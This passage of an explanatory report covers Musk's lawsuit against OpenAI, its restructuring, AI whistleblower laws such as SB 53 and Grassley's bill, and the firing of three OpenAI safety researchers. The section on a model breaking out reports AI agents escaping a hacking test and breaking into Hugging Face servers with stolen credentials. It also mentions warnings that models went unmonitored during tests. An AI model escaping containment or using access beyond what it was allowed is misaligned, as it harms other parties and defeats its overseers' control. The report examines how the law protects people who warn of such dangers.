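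A less obvious weakness is that the brief was only loosely connected to Musk's claim. He had to show that OpenAI broke a commitment attached to his donations. OpenAI said his direct donations stopped in 2017, and none of the twelve former employees had joined before 2018. They were therefore poorly placed to say what the company had promised him, though they could describe its promises to staff.

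One of the twelve apparently did testify at the trial. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who is almost certainly the Rosemary Campbell named in the brief. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the mission had drawn her to OpenAI, that the company had shifted from research towards commercial products, and that she left after it decided to dissolve her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She said OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

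### The attorneys general

Lessig also tried an approach that did not depend on Musk. On 23 April 2025, while the judge was still considering the brief, he and more than 30 others published "Not For Private Gain", an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell signed, as did nine former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the brief.

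These officials had power that Lessig's clients lacked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charities in the state and makes sure they use their assets for their original purposes. Delaware's attorney general had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated there. Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI needed the approval of both. Neither official had to prove that anyone had broken a promise to a donor in 2015. Earlier that month, Bonta had declined to join Musk's lawsuit, but he could still negotiate with OpenAI directly.

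The letter's signatories argued that giving up control would breach the nonprofit's special duty to its beneficiaries, the public, and would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its charitable purpose. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose much of their authority, which came from overseeing a charity, once the charity no longer ran the company. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information and make sure the nonprofit kept control.

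Two weeks earlier, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked Bonta to intervene, but it focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it gave up. Lessig and his co-signatories thought no price would be enough, because money would not let the nonprofit stop a dangerous project.

OpenAI replied with almost the same statement it had made about the brief, again saying that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. This time that was wrong; the group behind the letter said that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed it worked there.

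On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still intended to create a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit would control.

There is no direct evidence that Lessig's clients brought this about, though they had asked for it less than a month before. The judge had rejected their brief four days earlier, so it could have mattered only through publicity. OpenAI was also dealing with Musk's lawsuit, two groups of critics and two attorneys general whose approval it needed. The attorneys general are the most likely cause because they could stop the deal, and Murray and Andhov describe nearly a year of negotiation between the company and these officials. The open letter may have given them more leverage, but nobody has shown that it did.

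### Control on paper

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. A 26% stake would not normally be enough to control a company, so the foundation relies on special governance rights. OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta that set conditions for the new arrangement.

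The former employees therefore got part of what they wanted, since the nonprofit did not become an ordinary shareholder, as they had warned it could. It is much less clear whether the nonprofit can restrain the company in practice, because nearly the same people sit on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that appeared a year after the agreement, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board. In October 2026, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement had given the foundation a year to add one such director, and it appointed Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July 2026, sit on both boards. The review concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

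If a careful competitor were about to build artificial general intelligence, the foundation would have to decide under the merge-and-assist clause whether to make OpenAI stop competing. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and the company's investors would lose a fortune if they said yes. The directors might still do the right thing, since the law and the agreement require them to put the mission first. The overlap also has an advantage, because directors with a duty to the charity take part in the company's decisions from the start. But they would be a better check on the company if they had not already approved the decisions they were reviewing.

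Even an independent board needs to know what is happening inside the company. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, told the court in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Formal control would not have solved that problem. Directors in her position need information from others in the company, which depends on whether employees can safely report what they see.

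### The verdict

Musk's lawsuit continued after OpenAI changed its plan, and reached trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late.

The claim for breach of charitable trust had a three-year time limit. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the question was roughly whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out the two timelines. OpenAI said he was too late because it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the caps on profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the question because it depended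 on disputed facts.

The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026).

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" rather than technical, and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". He was partly right, since the jurors did make a factual finding about timing and evidently did not accept Musk's account of it. But they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had a charitable obligation to Musk, whether it broke one, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves improperly. The verdict therefore neither vindicates OpenAI nor supports the former employees on the issue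 they cared about.

Murray and Andhov argue more broadly that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. Musk was a donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers, but he could not get a decision on the merits. Lessig's clients had much less money and could not even get their brief accepted. The attorneys general, by contrast, obtained a binding agreement without a trial.

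Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) implies that he had already appealed, but the article reports only the announcement, and it is unclear whether he ever filed. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be unlikely to succeed, because the timing was a question of fact and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on such questions. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to stay within a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

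## Whistleblower laws for AI workers, August 2024 to December 2026

Lessig's clients got very little from the courts. Legislators had begun working on whistleblower protections before he filed the brief, and they made more progress. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place. It would also have protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

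### The campaign for SB 1047

On 7 August 2024 Lessig joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in urging Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders to support the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Under the bill, companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to train a model. The professors strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development, and said the public could not blindly trust companies to put safety first.

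On 23 August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. OpenAI had pointed to federal efforts instead, and they replied that none of those efforts protected whistleblowers.

They also praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they thought struck a fair balance with companies' intellectual property. This was a narrower right than the one both men had asked for in June, which included going public as a last resort, but it was easier to defend against Joshua Achiam's worry about leaks.

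Opponents mainly objected that the bill would stifle innovation. TIME reported that industry groups and investors also thought it would harm open-source developers and help China take the lead, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was especially critical. Opponents mostly attacked the requirement that developers give reasonable assurance that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The professors answered that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for open-source developers, who worried about what other people would do with their models, though Wiener had amended the bill to limit their liability.

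Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The dispute was about safety duties and hardly touched the whistleblower provisions, which probably made it easier for them to return a year later.

### What SB 53 protects

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced AI models, and the group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

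The whistleblower provisions apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. A safety tester would qualify, but a salesperson wouldn't, and most product engineers probably wouldn't either. An earlier version also covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis.

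Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The definition of "catastrophic" is very narrow. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If a tester believed a model could disable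 a hospital network, causing 20 deaths and $300 million in damage, that danger would not qualify.

The tester may have another option. SB 53 also requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that breaks its framework now violates the law, and an employee who reports a violation doesn't have to show that 50 people could be hurt. Staff outside the safety team can report it too, under California's older whistleblower statute. This option may be more useful than the danger provision, but that depends on what the company chose to put in its framework.

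SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, such as stopping a dismissal, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

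Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern, and brief directors every quarter. The channel resembles the one the June 2024 letter asked for, except that it is entirely internal.

### Grassley's bill and the "substantial and specific danger" standard

According to AIWI, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman in August 2024 about OpenAI's agreements. In May 2025, he introduced a federal bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let current and former employees and contractors report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.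 They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger can therefore be substantial without being catastrophic, but a vague or remote one does not qualify. Kokotajlo's general fear that advanced AI will end in disaster would probably fail this test, but a warning that a particular model had just helped a tester design a pathogen would probably pass. Bullock and Arnold also expect highly speculative fears to go unprotected.

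A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice the back pay owed plus interest, and damages that include legal costs.

Under the bill, companies could not use a contract to take these rights away. A worker could ignore a forced arbitration clause, which sends employment disputes to a private arbitrator before, or instead of, a court. The dispute could then be heard in public.

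Double back pay may not cover what a whistleblower loses, because much of the pay at AI companies is equity. If a researcher with a $300,000 salary were out of work for a year, the bill would award $600,000 plus interest, but the equity at stake could be worth several times as much. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want the remedies to mention equity explicitly because the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

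### Trade secrets, weak claims and other objections

Bullock and Arnold think Grassley's bill avoids the risk of exposing trade secrets to competitors, because it protects reports about danger only when they go to officials or to people inside the company. SB 53 has similar limits, and it also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Because of these limits, neither measure protects someone who goes to the press, even after every other channel has failed.

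Trade secret law could still cause trouble for whistleblowers under Grassley's bill. The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, but it does not amend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. An employee who revealed a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law might have to argue that the disclosure itself was lawful.

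Employers may also fear weak claims, for example from a poor performer who files a report with little substance to make dismissal harder. Grassley's bill partly guards against this, since the worker must reasonably believe what they report, and the company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employers would have less protection if Congress adopted a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

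Gitau and colleagues have the opposite worry about the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. They slightly overstate the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes there was such a failure, even if they are wrong. But nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response to a dangerous AI model, so a nervous employee would have to guess. Congress could delete the phrase, as they recommend.

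### The federal bills in December 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, contains its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say the federal proposals get most things right, including the reasonable-belief standard and the ban on forced arbitration, though they say this of the Great American AI Act only "to an extent". They consider Grassley's bill the strongest.

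In July, House members turned part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models. Such rules would help whistleblowers indirectly, since an employee could then report poor containment as a violation of law.

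None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. All were still pending in August, and it is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the whistleblower amendment. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Congress could also leave AI workers in California with less protection if it overrode state AI laws without passing strong whistleblower protections of its own. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, had led an earlier attempt to override state AI laws.

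### Warning that a model could break out

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

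Suppose an OpenAI engineer had foreseen this and, while the model was still being tested, had warned a federal cybersecurity agency that the model could escape and reach another company's systems. Suppose OpenAI had then fired her.

In 2024, she would probably have had no clear legal protection. California's statute protected reports of law-breaking, but no law specified how securely OpenAI had to confine a model, and no break-in had happened yet. She could have argued that an escape would lead to illegal hacking, but hacking laws are aimed at people who intend to break in. A court might have protected her on public policy grounds, as Stephen Kohn argued in 2024, but she could not have counted on it.

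SB 53 would help her if her job involved assessing safety risks. The agency is a federal authority, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers the law lists. But the Hugging Face break-in does not appear to have come anywhere near the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She could argue that a model able to break into Hugging Face might break into a hospital or a power company next, and a court would have to decide whether she had reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor models under test and was not doing so.

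Grassley's bill would be easier for her to use. It would cover her whatever her job and would set no minimum number of casualties. Her warning is specific because it concerns a particular model and kind of failure, and an attack on a company that many developers rely on could well be substantial. OpenAI's best defence would be that it had responded appropriately, perhaps by tightening the test environment after she complained. The bill's protection for reporting security lapses would not help her much, because it concerns people stealing AI rather than AI breaking out.

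Small changes to the example would alter the result:

| Who warns whom | SB 53 | Grassley's bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester warns a federal agency of a catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected if the tester reasonably thinks the company responded badly |
| The tester warns of a serious danger below the catastrophic threshold | Protected only if the company also broke the law | Protected on the same condition |
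| A contractor warns the agency | Not protected | Protected on the same condition |
| An outside evaluator, with no contract of their own with the company, warns the agency | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| An employee warns a journalist or a private safety group | Not protected | Not protected |

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The last row of the table became important in October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit it.

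OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish the details.

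The three published a joint letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked to the press or acted improperly with METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and IT had never completed her request to remove it. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and all three said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

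The two accounts overlap because both concern how staff handled information. For Korbak and Balesni, the dispute is largely about whether their contacts with outsiders were authorised. A company can have good reasons to control what information its staff share with outsiders, even with a safety group. But OpenAI has not shown its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether these were serious breaches or a pretext.

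Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who are critics of OpenAI, noted in their opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company's president had signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators two days before the dismissals. The timing is awkward, but it does not explain the dismissals.

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect an employee for sharing information with METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of the company. SB 53 could apply if one of the three had reported a qualifying danger to a manager and could show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove its explanation for the dismissal in court by clear and convincing evidence.

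On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until there was independent oversight. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. It is unclear whether it did. Constantin also mentions reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

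The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees' case is close to the imaginary engineer's, except that they kept their warning inside the company. SB 53 could protect employees from retaliation for such a warning, but it would not make executives act on it. If the two had then gone to a federal agency, they, like the engineer, could not have been sure that the danger was catastrophic enough.
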